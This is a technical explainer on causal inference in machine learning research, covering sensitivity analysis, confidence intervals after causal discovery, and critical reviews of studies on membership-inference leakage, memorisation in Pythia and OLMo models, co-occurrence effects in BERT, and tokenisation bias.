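SE is the standard error of the estimate and df is the regression's degrees of freedom, roughly the number of rows minus the number of coefficients. R²_D is the share of the remaining variation in the treatment that the confounder would explain, after accounting for the recorded variables. R²_Y is the corresponding share for the outcome, after also accounting for the treatment.

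Suppose the estimated effect is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.02 and 100 degrees of freedom, and a hidden confounder would explain 10% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome. Then

|bias| = 0.02 × √(100 × 0.10 × 0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 0.021

If the confounder made the effect look larger than it is, the corrected estimate would be about 0.079. Its standard error is still about 0.02, so the 95% interval would run from 0.04 to 0.12 and still exclude zero.

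The robustness value is how much of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome a confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. With f equal to the estimate divided by SE × √df, here 0.5, it is

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²) ≈ 0.39

A confounder that explained 39% of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome would account for the whole estimate, and one that explained 26% of both would be enough for the 95% interval to reach zero. In the extreme case, a confounder that explained all the remaining variation in the outcome would need to explain only 20% of the remaining variation in the treatment to account for the whole estimate.

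More runs don't make the estimate more robust to confounding. With 10,000 degrees of freedom and the same scatter, the standard error would fall to 0.002, but the bias in the example would still be 0.021.

Whether 39% is reassuring depends on which confounders might be missing. Researchers often compare a hidden confounder with a recorded one, but the percentages for the two are shares of different totals. Suppose model size explains 20% of the variation in the gap that the other recorded variables leave unexplained. An equally strong hidden confounder would explain 0.2/0.8, or 25%, of the variation that remains once size is also in the regression. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett's *sensemakr* describes free software for these calculations and shows that the formula also gives the maximum bias from several hidden confounders with the same combined strength.

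Training each configuration with several seeds complicates the sensitivity analysis. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, studies treatments that are the same for everyone in a group, such as a county's exposure to rising seas. A confounder of such a treatment can explain differences between counties but not within them, so analysing individuals makes the result look more fragile than it is. In one study of attitudes to climate policy, only 32% of the remaining variation was between counties, and correcting for this raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%. When the treatment is model size or another training setting, configurations correspond to counties and seeds to individuals, so analysing one row per configuration avoids the problem.

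The formula measures only the bias from leaving out a variable. It assumes that the regression with the hidden confounder included would give the right answer, which is false if the researcher has also adjusted for a mediator or a collider.

### Confidence intervals after choosing a graph

Ordinary confidence intervals are calculated as if the graph were fixed in advance, so they are usually too narrow when an algorithm chose the graph from the same records. Strieder (2021) warns in *Confidence in Causal Discovery with Linear Causal Models* that such intervals can "drastically fail" to account for uncertainty about the graph.

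Suppose a table has 100 rows and ten unrelated variables. Adding an arrow between two variables improves the BIC score if their correlation is stronger than about 0.21. The probability that at least one of the 45 pairs passes this threshold by chance is nearly 80%. A correlation that strong is also enough for an ordinary 95% interval to exclude zero, so an arrow added by chance will also appear to have a significant effect if the effect is estimated from the same table.

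In *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery*, Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022) use the term "double dipping" for choosing a causal graph and estimating an effect from the same data. They simulated unrelated variables, fitted a graph with a greedy search, and computed an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the effect represented by one of its arrows. With ten variables, the intervals missed the true effect more than 5% of the time, even with 10,000 rows.

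They compare three remedies:

- **Stricter intervals.** The researcher divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidate graphs. With the 25 possible graphs of three variables, each interval has to be at the 99.8% level, which makes it about 58% wider. With ten variables there are more than 10¹⁸ graphs, and the intervals become almost five times as wide.
- **Data splitting.** One half of the records chooses the graph and the other half estimates the effect. With 100 configurations, this makes the intervals about 40% wider and raises the correlation needed for an arrow from 0.21 to 0.27. All seeds of a configuration have to stay in the same half.
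- **Noisy selection.** The algorithm adds random noise to the graphs' scores before choosing, so the choice depends less on accidents in the data. The intervals still have to be somewhat stricter, but the correction doesn't depend on the number of graphs.

For noisy selection among a list of graphs, the error rate allowed for each interval is

α̃ = (α − γ) × exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n log(2/γ)/2))

where α is the desired error rate, n is the number of rows, γ is a small allowance between 0 and α, and a smaller ε means more noise. With α = 0.05, γ = 0.01, n = 100 and ε = 0.05, α̃ is about 0.016, which makes the intervals roughly 23% wider. More noise allows narrower intervals but makes a wrong graph more likely. In the simulations, noisy selection recovered graphs better than data splitting as the number of variables grew.

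All three remedies give valid intervals for the quantity defined by the chosen graph. If that graph leaves out a confounder, an interval can be valid for the adjusted difference but fail to contain the causal effect. *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery* (2024) targets the true effect when an algorithm selects the graph by testing independences.

A researcher can also report the union of the intervals from all the candidate graphs. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, proves that for linear models with normally distributed noise, this union contains the true effect at least 95% of the time if the true graph is among the candidates. In the earlier example with 100 configurations, the graph size → gap → attack accuracy gives an interval of 0.11 to 0.49 for the effect of size, and the equivalent graph size ←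 gap → attack accuracy gives −0.22 to 0.22. The union runs from −0.22 to 0.49, so a researcher who reported only the first interval would wrongly appear to rule out zero. With 10,000 configurations, the union would shrink to two short ranges around 0 and 0.3, but a single interval would still have to cover everything between them.

Zhao also shows that some uncertain arrows matter much more than others. Suppose a researcher doesn't know whether the separation score affects the gap or the gap affects the score. If the link between them is weak, both graphs give nearly the same effect of the gap on attacks. But suppose the link is strong, and the only clue to its direction is a setting that affects the gap and has no other direct effects. The setting should be correlated with the score if the gap affects the score, and independent of it if the score affects the gap. When the setting barely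 affects the gap, the correlation is close to zero either way, and the two graphs can still give very different effects. An interval that accounts for this uncertainty has to cover both effects, and varying the setting more widely would help more than repeating the same runs.

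## A causal-graph study of why classifiers reveal their training data

The clearest application of do-calculus to training is a 2022 study by Baluta and colleagues of why classifiers leak their training data. They carried out the whole procedure, from choosing variables to estimating effects. They collected nine claims about why membership inference attacks work and tested each one on causal graphs fitted to training records. The study covers small image classifiers and predates the current generation of models.

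### The networks and the attacks

The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Baluta and colleagues used a simple network with one hidden layer for MNIST and three larger architectures for the other two datasets. They trained each architecture at five widths (wider networks have more parameters) and on either 1,000 or 5,000 images, although each dataset has at least 50,000. Networks overfit easily with so little data, and in one configuration the accuracy gap reached 91 points.

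The study also used two loss functions, which measure the error that training reduces. Cross-entropy penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. Squared error penalises the squared distance between the network's outputs and the correct answer.

Five of the six attacks use shadow models, networks the attacker trains to imitate the target. The attacker knows which examples each shadow model was trained on, so it can train a second classifier to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in that model's training data.

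| Attack | What the attacker uses |
|---|---|
| Multiple-shadow | Outputs of several shadow models |
| Single-shadow, four versions | Outputs of one shadow model: the full list of probabilities (top ten for CIFAR-100) or only the top three, with or without the correct label |
| Threshold | The target's loss on the example |

For each configuration, Baluta and colleagues trained between 30 and 180 networks on different samples of the data and ran each attack 30 times. They averaged the results and gave their tool, Etio, a list of 19 required and forbidden arrows. They then fitted a separate graph for each combination of attack, loss function and strength of weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps a network's weights small.

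Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022) don't state how many rows they fitted each graph to. Their settings imply about 140 configurations for cross-entropy, with 60 for each CIFAR dataset and 20 for MNIST, and about 80 for squared error, which they didn't use on CIFAR-100. The tables may be longer, because their code repository stores attack results from epochs 400 and 500 and merges them into one summary. The extra rows would add little information, since two snapshots of the same run are far from independent.

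Adding an arrow improves the BIC score only if the partial correlation is above about 0.19 with 140 rows, or about 0.23 with 80 rows. The graphs may therefore lack some real but modest effects, especially those for squared error.

### From claims to do-queries

The claim "overfitting causes the attack" is too vague to estimate, because it doesn't specify a measurable treatment or a particular attack. Baluta and colleagues took both from the paper that made the claim, which used the accuracy gap and the multiple-shadow attack. They then expressed the claim as a do-query to test whether the average treatment effect of the gap on attack accuracy differs from zero.

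If the fitted graph has no directed path from the gap to attack accuracy, the effect is zero. Otherwise, the DoWhy software finds a set of variables to adjust for and estimates the effect by linear regression.

Other claims needed more interpretation. One was that shadow models work because similar networks trained on similar data behave alike. Baluta and colleagues used the variance of predictions to measure how differently the networks behave, then tested the claim by asking how that variance affects attack accuracy. They interpreted another claim, that a single shadow model is enough, as a prediction that variance has no effect on the single-shadow attack.

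The study tested nine claims for each of two loss functions, giving 18 hypotheses. It counted nine hypotheses as supported and seven as refuted, and left two undecided because an effect was not statistically significant. The table shows six of the nine claims.

| Claimed cause | Attack | Effect with cross-entropy | Effect with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Multiple-shadow | 0.30, supported | 0, refuted |
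| Variance on new data | Multiple-shadow | 0.94, supported | 0.20 (not significant), undecided |
| Number of parameters | Multiple-shadow | 0.15, supported | −0.005, supported |
| Training-set size | Multiple-shadow | −0.11, supported | −0.09, supported |
| Separation between members and non-members | Single-shadow, top three | 0.27, supported | 0, refuted |
| Difference between test and training loss | Threshold | 1.47 (not significant), undecided | −0.67, supported |

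Baluta and colleagues conclude that no single cause explains all six attacks and that the causes depend on the loss function. They give the largest role to variance and to bias, which measures how far the average prediction is from the truth.

### Problems with the verdicts

Baluta and colleagues could count any nonzero effect as support for a hypothesis, whatever its size or direction. The effect of model size was −0.005, which is tiny and goes against the usual claim that larger models leak more. They say that size has no significant influence in this case, but they still count the hypothesis as valid because the effect isn't exactly zero. Baluta's later doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), adds that model size is a cause only "to a very small degree in some cases".

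The estimated effect of variance, 0.94, is also unexpectedly positive. If attacks succeed because shadow models resemble the target, more variance should make attacks less accurate, since it makes the networks less alike. But high variance on new data may be a sign that each network has memorised peculiarities of its own sample, which would help an attacker.

The effect of −0.67 for the loss difference is harder to explain. The original claim was that a larger loss difference helps the threshold attack, and the loss difference had a correlation of 0.98 with the attack's success in these records. Adjusting for other variables can reverse the sign of a correlation, but one this strong leaves very little variation for them to explain. The negative estimate more likely arose because the regression included variables that nearly determine the loss difference, which makes its coefficient unreliable.

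Two of the refutations for squared error are also weak. The study rejected the claim that one shadow model is enough because variance on new data had an effect of 0.24, but the appendix gives a p-value of 0.051 for that effect, just above the study's limit of 0.05. The study also rejected the claim that attacks using the top three probabilities work the same way as attacks using the full list, but every effect in that comparison was zero or far from significant, so there was no evidence of a difference.

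The estimate that the accuracy gap has no effect under squared error is also doubtful. For these networks, the gap's correlation with the multiple-shadow attack was 0.95. Baluta and colleagues note that this attack does about as well as guessing that every correctly labelled example is a member, and the accuracy of that guess depends only on the gap. If the shadow attack works similarly, a wider gap must make it more accurate. The search may have left out the arrow from the gap to the attack because other variables, such as the loss difference, carry almost the same information.

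Small changes to an attack could also change the estimates a lot. With cross-entropy, the separation score had no effect on the single-shadow attack that used the full list of probabilities. When the attacker also had the correct label, the effect was −0.29, so clearer separation made the attack less effective. The two versions may really work differently, or the fitted graphs may be unstable.

### Missing variables and linear equations

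The list of variables leaves out the dataset, the architecture and the learning-rate schedule, all of which could affect both the gap and the attack. Omitting architecture is a serious problem because Baluta and colleagues had themselves shown that the relationship between the gap and attack accuracy reversed within each architecture. Adjusting for the number of parameters helps only partly, since two architectures with the same number can behave differently. Baluta acknowledges in the thesis that the method assumes no unrecorded common causes.

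The comparison between loss functions has a similar problem. The cross-entropy graphs include CIFAR-100 and the squared-error graphs don't, so some of the differences may come from the dataset. The effects of variance, 0.94 and 0.20, are also in different units. For squared error, variance is an average squared distance between outputs, while for cross-entropy it is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

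Linear equations also can't represent an effect that changes direction. Baluta and colleagues say that as networks trained with cross-entropy loss grow, variance first rises and then falls, so beyond some point a larger network may be harder to attack. A linear equation gives model size a single effect, which averages over the rise and the fall.

Some of the estimates are too large to be changes in accuracy, which can only vary between 0 and 1. The appendix lists effects of bias on new data of up to 4 for ordinary cross-entropy networks, and between −76 and 107 for those with stronger weight decay, though the latter are not significant. These numbers make more sense as slopes, the change in accuracy per unit of bias, if bias varied by much less than one unit. But a slope's size depends on the units, and the paper doesn't give the two treatment values behind each estimate, so it is hard to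 check the conclusion that bias and variance matter more than model size or the gap.

Intervening on bias is as ambiguous as intervening on the accuracy gap, because loss is the sum of bias and variance. Baluta and colleagues calculate bias by subtracting variance from loss, so their rules allow arrows from loss and variance to bias. These arrows follow the order of the calculation, which needn't be the order of cause and effect.

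The effect of training-set size is the most credible. Baluta and colleagues chose the size themselves and trained every architecture and width at both sizes, so a difference in averages would estimate its effect without a causal graph. If the estimates refer to the change from 1,000 to 5,000 images, that change made the multiple-shadow attack less accurate by roughly 11 percentage points with cross-entropy and 9 with squared error. Attacks became less accurate even though the attacker's shadow models also received 5,000 images instead of 1,000.

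The evidence for the graphs is their predictive accuracy; neither the paper nor its appendices compare an estimated effect with the result of directly setting the same variable. In 20 rounds, Baluta and colleagues fitted the equations to 80% of the rows and predicted attack accuracy in the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual values was above 0.90 in all 24 combinations of attack, loss function and weight decay. With the best single variable, the correlation was 0.03 to 0.22 lower in 17 combinations and about the same in the other seven. For the threshold attack with cross-entropy, it was 0.75 with the best single variable and 0.97 with the graph. For the multiple-shadow attack, it was 0.98 with the accuracy gap alone.

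A causally wrong graph can predict just as well as a correct one. A regression on several variables would have been a fairer baseline than a single variable. Because the split was random, the test rows usually had close neighbours among the training rows, such as the same architecture at a slightly different width. Holding out a whole dataset or architecture would have been a harder test. Baluta and colleagues write that their method "does not guarantee that the obtained graph represents the true causal graph". They say that finding the true graph is infeasible in their setting, so they aim for good predictions instead.

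### Weight decay and MemGuard

Baluta and colleagues also used the graphs to study two defences. They retrained every configuration with ten times the weight decay. Separately, they tested MemGuard, which alters a model's output probabilities without changing its accuracy. They then fitted new graphs and compared the effects. The figures below are for cross-entropy.

| Defence | Cause | Attack | Effect before | Effect after |
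|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Variance on new data | Single-shadow, full list and label | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Weight decay | Accuracy gap | Single-shadow, full list and label | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Weight decay | Accuracy gap | Multiple-shadow | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| MemGuard | Variance on new data | Single-shadow, top three | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| MemGuard | Accuracy gap | Single-shadow, top three | 0.18 | 0.08 |
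| MemGuard | Separation score | Single-shadow, top three | 0.27 | 0.14 |

They conclude that both defences weaken some causes without removing all of them, and that MemGuard does more. But the size of an effect doesn't measure how much the model leaks. If weight decay narrows the gap from 40 points to 20 while the gap's effect in the table stays at 0.29 per unit, attack accuracy still falls by about 6 points.

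Estimating the total effect of weight decay required no causal graph, because weight decay is a setting the researchers chose. Baluta and colleagues had the same configurations at both strengths of weight decay and could have subtracted one average attack accuracy from the other, but the paper reports only the changes in the estimated effects. They could also have used these runs to test the graphs, by fitting a graph to the networks with weaker weight decay and using it to predict attack accuracy for the others. This would have checked whether the graph's equations still held under a real intervention.

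### Later evidence on the causes of leakage

Researchers still often explain leakage by overfitting. Chen and colleagues argue that a network that memorises peculiarities of its training data gives noticeably different outputs for members and non-members, a difference that attacks exploit. Khalil and colleagues found that a larger network had both a wider accuracy gap and more successful attacks, and attribute this to overfitting. Neither study varied the accuracy gap alone. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) adds that several studies overfitted their models deliberately, and that larger and more diverse training sets generally make attacks less precise. Results from networks trained on 1,000 images may therefore not generalise well to models trained on far more data.

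Later studies of language models intervened directly on the suspected causes. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Their attack compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of 128 reference models, some trained on the text and some not. Each model's training set was a random half of a larger pool, so the texts it was trained on didn't differ systematically from the rest of the pool.

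When Hayes and colleagues gave every model 20 tokens per parameter and trained it for one pass, larger models were not consistently easier to attack. The AUC was 0.59 for 10 million parameters, 0.70 for 85 million, 0.55 for 489 million, 0.65 for 604 million and 0.55 for 1 billion. They had expected it to stay roughly the same across sizes, and suggest that small differences between training runs may explain some of the variation. When they kept the amount of data fixed, attacks did better on larger models. The effect of model size therefore depends on whether the developer also adds data, so a query about size has to specify what happens to the training set.

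*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that, for a model of fixed size, attacks became less successful as the training set grew, and failed for the average example once the set passed a certain size. This agrees with the 2022 estimate of the effect of training-set size, which came from a very different kind of model.

Repetition may matter more than either, and the 2022 graphs had no variable for it. Hayes and colleagues trained one model once on a full dataset and another twice on half of it, so both processed the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.62 for the first model and 0.74 for the second. The second model also saw fewer different texts, so the comparison doesn't fully separate repetition from dataset size.

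In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) varied repetition on its own. They reran the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with documents inserted into its training data. They first paired the documents by source, length and difficulty, then flipped a coin to choose which one in each pair to insert. The institute's own run used the same data in the same order, apart from the replaced text, so it showed how the model would have turned out without the insertions.

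For scientific papers, the effect on the model's log-likelihood grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies:

| Copies inserted | Effect per token (nats) | Inserted papers detected, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The detection rates are rough because each number of copies above one had only about 100 pairs. The increase is still far too large to come from chance results in a few papers.

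The timing of a document also matters, although this isn't visible in the finished model. Banaei and colleagues examined checkpoints saved during training and found that early documents had a much larger immediate effect than late ones, probably because the learning rate was still high, but lost about four-fifths of it as training continued. Late documents kept most of their smaller effect. By the end of training, early and late documents had almost the same effect, so someone who examined only the final model might wrongly conclude that it forgets nothing. The larger initial effect of early documents and their greater forgetting nearly cancelled, a violation of faithfulness that would lead a graph-fitting algorithm to leave out an arrow from timing to leakage.

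The insertions also improved the model's predictions on held-out scientific papers by 0.042 nats per token, more than the 0.023 that a paper gained from being inserted once. This is the interference between training examples that Even and colleagues analyse. Without comparable papers that the model didn't train on, a researcher could mistake its familiarity with a subject for evidence that it trained on a particular paper.

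How much a model appears to leak also depends on the attack. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), no attack did significantly better than guessing on Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, once the members and non-members came from a cleaned split of the same data. Someone who used the accuracy of those attacks as the outcome would find no effect of model size. But Banaei and colleagues found that attacks without a reference model stayed within 0.07 of the chance AUC of 0.5, even on documents that had measurably changed the model. The AUC was 0.77 when the institute's own run was the reference. A graph with attack accuracy as its outcome can therefore miss a cause of leakage if the attack is too weak to detect the change.

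## Effects of training data on a language model's predictions

A language model that completes "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago" may do so only because the two names often appear in the same sentence. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate how much such associations contribute to models' answers in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. Retraining the models on altered text would have been too expensive, so they used counts from the training text and the predictions of models that were already trained. This early work studied BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word and are tiny by current standards.

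### Three explanations for a factual answer

Each record combines a subject, an object, a relation and a pattern for wording the relation, such as "[X] is the capital of [Y]". The researchers fill in the subject and hide the object, and the model predicts the hidden object from those that a database of facts lists for that relation. They test three explanations for the model's predictions.

| Explanation | Treatment | Adjustment variables | Matched comparison |
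|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match: the model repeats a memorised sentence | The full sentence is in the training text | Pattern, fact, and how often subject and object share a sentence | The same fact in a wording that is not in the text |
| Pattern and object: the model ignores the subject | The object is the one most often found with the pattern | Whether the full sentence is in the text | The same prompt, with the pattern's second most frequent object |
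| Subject and object: the model ignores the wording | The object is the one that most often shares a sentence with the subject | How often they share a sentence | The same prompt, with the subject's second most frequent object |

Elazar and colleagues drew the causal graph by hand, revising it until they all agreed. In their graph, facts about the world affect which names appear together. Facts, patterns and these co-occurrences produce the sentences that make up the dataset, and the dataset shapes the trained model. The model and the prompt determine the prediction.

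The back-door criterion then gives a formula for each explanation. For the subject and object it is

P(match | do(lead)) = Σ_c P(match | lead, c) P(c)

Lead is 1 if the object in the row is the one that appears most often with the subject, and 0 otherwise. The count c is the number of sentences that contain both the subject and the object, grouped into five bins from at most one sentence to more than a thousand. Match is 1 if the model predicts the object in the row. The effect is the result for lead = 1 minus the result for lead = 0.

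A model that completes "Safari is a product of" with "Apple" may have learned the fact. The researchers therefore added 194 prompts that require the same kind of answer but have a different meaning, such as "Safari was sold to". If a model still answers "Apple", its answer probably depends little on the wording.

The researchers tested 32 models: two sizes of BERT, 25 more copies of the smaller size trained with different random seeds, four sizes of a variant called ALBERT, and one copy of another variant, RoBERTa. They trained the RoBERTa copy themselves because the original model's training data are not public. All 32 learned from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

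| Model | Exact match | Pattern and object | Subject and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 copies of BERT-base, average | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |
| The same architectures with random weights | −0.77 to 0.08 | −3.52 to 3.58 | −0.12 to 0.48 |

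The subject-object effect is the largest for every trained model except RoBERTa. RoBERTa was trained on the same text as BERT, so the counts alone don't determine the effect. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from an extra training task about pairs of sentences, which was used for BERT and ALBERT but not RoBERTa.

The effects also vary widely between relations, which the averages don't show. Across the 25 copies of BERT-base, the estimated subject-object effect was 57.7 points for a product's manufacturer and 57.6 for capitals, but only 1.9 for places of birth, the relation in the Obama example.

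The bottom row of the table is a control. A network with random weights has learned nothing from the text, so its effects should be near zero, and most are. The pattern-object effects are noisier, which makes ALBERT-base's 3.10 hard to tell from chance.

### What the outcome measures

The two co-occurrence estimates depend on an unusual outcome. These are two matched rows from the study:

| Prompt | Object in the row | Shared sentences | Most frequent partner? | Prediction | Match? |
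|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safari is a product of | Apple | 269 | Yes | Apple | Yes |
| Safari is a product of | Google | 256 | No | Apple | No |

The prompt, the model and the prediction are identical in both rows. Only the object that the researchers compare with the prediction is different. The treatment therefore decides which answer they check, and the outcome can change although the prediction does not. If A is the subject's most frequent partner and B is the runner-up, then, apart from the weighting by bins, the estimate is

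P(prediction = A) − P(prediction = B)

BERT-base chose the most frequently co-occurring partner 18.54 percentage points more often than the second most frequent one. Elazar and colleagues interpret this difference as the share of predictions that depend on co-occurrence, which is a stronger claim.

Retraining would answer a different question. A researcher would change the text so that B became the most frequent partner, train again, and see how often the model still chose A:

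P(prediction = A | do(A leads)) − P(prediction = A | do(B leads))

The two quantities are equal if the model would choose A, once A was no longer the most frequent partner, exactly as often as it now chooses B. This assumption would be reasonable if A and B differed only in their counts, but the most frequent partner is often also the right answer. For example, Apple appears in the same sentences as Safari because Apple makes Safari, and some of those sentences state that fact.

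Suppose a model answers A to 30 of 100 prompts and B to 11, so the estimated effect is 19 points. Suppose also that it learned 19 of the A answers from sentences that state the fact, and that the counts did not influence its other answers. If we added irrelevant sentences until B had the higher count and then retrained the model, its answers would stay the same and the measured effect would be zero.

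The Safari rows also show that the treatment can be a very small change in the data. Fourteen more sentences with Google would make Google the most frequent partner, and few people would expect that to alter the model's answer. The treatment is "yes" both for Safari and for Paris, even though France leads Germany by 31,535 sentences to 3,042.

The controls with random weights can't settle whether counts or knowledge explain the estimates, because a random network has learned neither. In a more relevant control, Elazar and colleagues scored a hypothetical model that always answers correctly, and its subject-object effect was only 0.23. This suggests that correct answers alone would not produce a large effect. The result is surprising, though, because for questions about capitals the correct country should usually be the one that appears most often with the capital. The researchers attribute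 it to their experimental design without giving details. One of the paper's example rows also lists a prediction of "France" as not matching France, which may be a misprint but makes the scoring harder to check.

The extra prompts help only partly. For example, a model completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". It may have been following the counts, or it may have learned the fact but failed to account for "not".

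The exact-match estimate avoids this problem because its matched rows use different prompts, so the prediction can change. However, it lacks overlap. The formula requires holding both the fact and the pattern fixed, but for a given fact and pattern, the sentence is either in the training text or not. The study therefore compares different wordings of the same fact, and the wordings found in the text may be more natural ones that models complete better. The always-correct model gives the same answer whatever the wording, so its effect should be zero, but the estimate was 1.62, more than half of BERT-base's 2.95.

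Elazar and colleagues call hidden confounding the "Achilles heel" of studies like theirs and leave sensitivity analysis to future work. One possible confounder is that a subject's name can contain the object's name, as in "Ferrari 365 is a product of Ferrari", an item in a version of the same fact collection. A model can answer such a prompt by copying a word from it, and the two names will also often appear in the same sentence in the training data. The manufacturer relation, where such names are common, had the largest subject-object effect of any relation.

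### Memorisation across checkpoints

A researcher needs fewer assumptions about language if the training procedure randomised the order of the texts. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used this randomness in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to measure memorisation, which they define as the effect that training on a text has on how well the model predicts that text.

They studied the eight Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout training and the order in which the models saw the texts. The developers had shuffled the texts beforehand, so nothing about a text influenced when the models saw it, and a causal graph would have no arrow pointing into the treatment.

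The simplest estimate subtracts the average log-likelihood of held-out texts from that of trained texts at the same checkpoint. This works if both groups are random samples from the same source. Difference-in-differences allows the groups to start at different levels, because it compares their changes:

τ(g, c) = [Y_c(g) − Y_g−1(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_g−1(∞)]

Here Y_c(g) is the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint c, of the texts the model trained on at step g. The symbol ∞ stands for texts it never trained on, and g − 1 is the last checkpoint before step g.

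For example, suppose the average log-likelihood of the trained texts rises from −4,500 before the model trains on them to −4,440 at a later checkpoint, while that of the held-out texts rises from −4,450 to −4,410. The trained texts gained 60 and the held-out texts gained 40, so memorisation accounts for the difference of 20. Because the trained texts were harder to predict from the start, comparing only the later values would give −30, as if training on a text made the model worse at predicting it.

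The method rests on two assumptions:

- **Parallel trends.** Without training on them, the texts in the batch would have improved by as much as the held-out texts did.
- **No anticipation.** Training on a text has no effect before it happens.

Parallel trends is an assumption about amounts, which arrows in a causal graph cannot express. Shuffling makes it plausible here, but the developers had removed duplicates only from the training texts. If the held-out texts contain more repeated boilerplate, the model may improve on them at a different rate. The estimate also leaves out any interference between examples that helps trained and held-out texts equally, because the subtraction removes it.

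Lesci and colleagues evaluated 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts at 96 checkpoints, about a thousand steps apart. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest model showed no lasting memorisation. In the others, memorisation declined after the model trained on a text and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. The pattern over time was similar enough across sizes that the results for the 410-million-parameter model predicted those for the 12-billion-parameter one.

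The immediate effect of a text was stronger early in training and rose and fell with the learning rate. But by the end of the first pass through the data, the models had memorised the most recent texts best, and many earlier estimates were no longer statistically significant. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates early in training store a text strongly and then overwrite it, while small updates later on preserve it. An earlier study of Pythia found no effect of a text's position, and they attribute the difference in results to different measures and statistics.

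In Banaei and colleagues' randomised insertions into OLMo 2's training data, early and late documents ended up with almost the same effect, which only partly agrees with the Pythia study. Their experiment covered only the last stage of pretraining, so the two results need not conflict. A non-significant effect in the Pythia study is also weak evidence of complete forgetting, since each group contains only about a hundred texts.

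Retraining would not necessarily reproduce these numbers even if both assumptions hold. Studies that retrain many models, with and without a given text, average the results over random seeds and data orders, so they measure how much an architecture tends to memorise. Lesci and colleagues estimate what one specific model memorised, which is more relevant to someone worried about a model already in use, but they can estimate it only for groups of texts.

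Another common measure counts a text as memorised if the model can reproduce its ending from its beginning. This assumes that the model could not have done so without training on the text. The assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual passage, but a model can complete a short, predictable phrase it has never seen.

Random splits can also help estimate the effects of other training decisions. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) uses the split between training and test documents in the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, to estimate how giving documents extra weight in training affects memorisation. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the differences between trained and held-out documents were small compared with the natural differences between sources. Comparing Wikipedia directly with another source would therefore have mostly measured how predictable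 each one is. The paper recommends that developers keep such random splits so that others can study their decisions afterwards.

### A cutoff in the vocabulary

The rule for building a model's vocabulary provides another way to estimate an effect from a single training run. Language models process text as tokens, and a string such as "hello" may be one token or two, perhaps "he" and "llo". In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) asked how giving a string its own token changes the probability that a trained model assigns to it.

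Comparing strings inside and outside the vocabulary would be misleading, because strings in the vocabulary tend to be more common. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used method for building vocabularies, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance, such as 32,000 tokens. Every possible token therefore has a rank, which alone determines whether it is included.

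This makes rank the only back-door variable, but a researcher can't adjust for it in the usual way. All strings ranked above the cutoff have their own token and all those below it do not, so there is no overlap at any rank. Regression discontinuity replaces overlap with an assumption of continuity: without the change in treatment, average outcomes would vary smoothly with rank across the cutoff. A string that just missed the vocabulary can then stand in for one that just got in. The estimate is the value of ψ that minimises

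Σ (Y_v − f(rank_v) − ψW_v)²

where Y_v is the average log-probability of string v, W_v is 1 if it has its own token and 0 if not, and f is a smooth function, here a straight line.

Lesci and colleagues trained their own models because developers rarely publish which tokens would have been added to the vocabulary next. They used 5,000 strings around the cutoff. In a model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000, the log-probability was −7.72 just inside the cutoff and −10.60 just outside. This difference of 2.88 nats means that having its own token made a string about 17 times as probable. The effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7, in a model with 850 million parameters, and similar in one with 340 million.

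The effect would be zero in a perfect model, which would assign a string its true probability however the tokeniser split it. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to all 32,000 tokens gives one token a probability of 1/32,000 and a pair of tokens 1/32,000², so its effect is log 32,000, or about 10.4 nats. In the 57-million-parameter model, the effect fell sharply in the first 2,000 training steps but then slowly rose, although we might expect training to reduce it steadily towards zero.

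The estimate is fairly robust to how the researchers fit the line. It was unstable with fewer than about 500 strings around the cutoff but settled with at least 1,000 on each side, and more flexible curves gave similar answers. Its main limitation is that it applies only to strings near the cutoff. The effect on very common words could differ, although the fitted lines were almost flat within the range studied. The effect was smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000, where the strings near the cutoff are more common.

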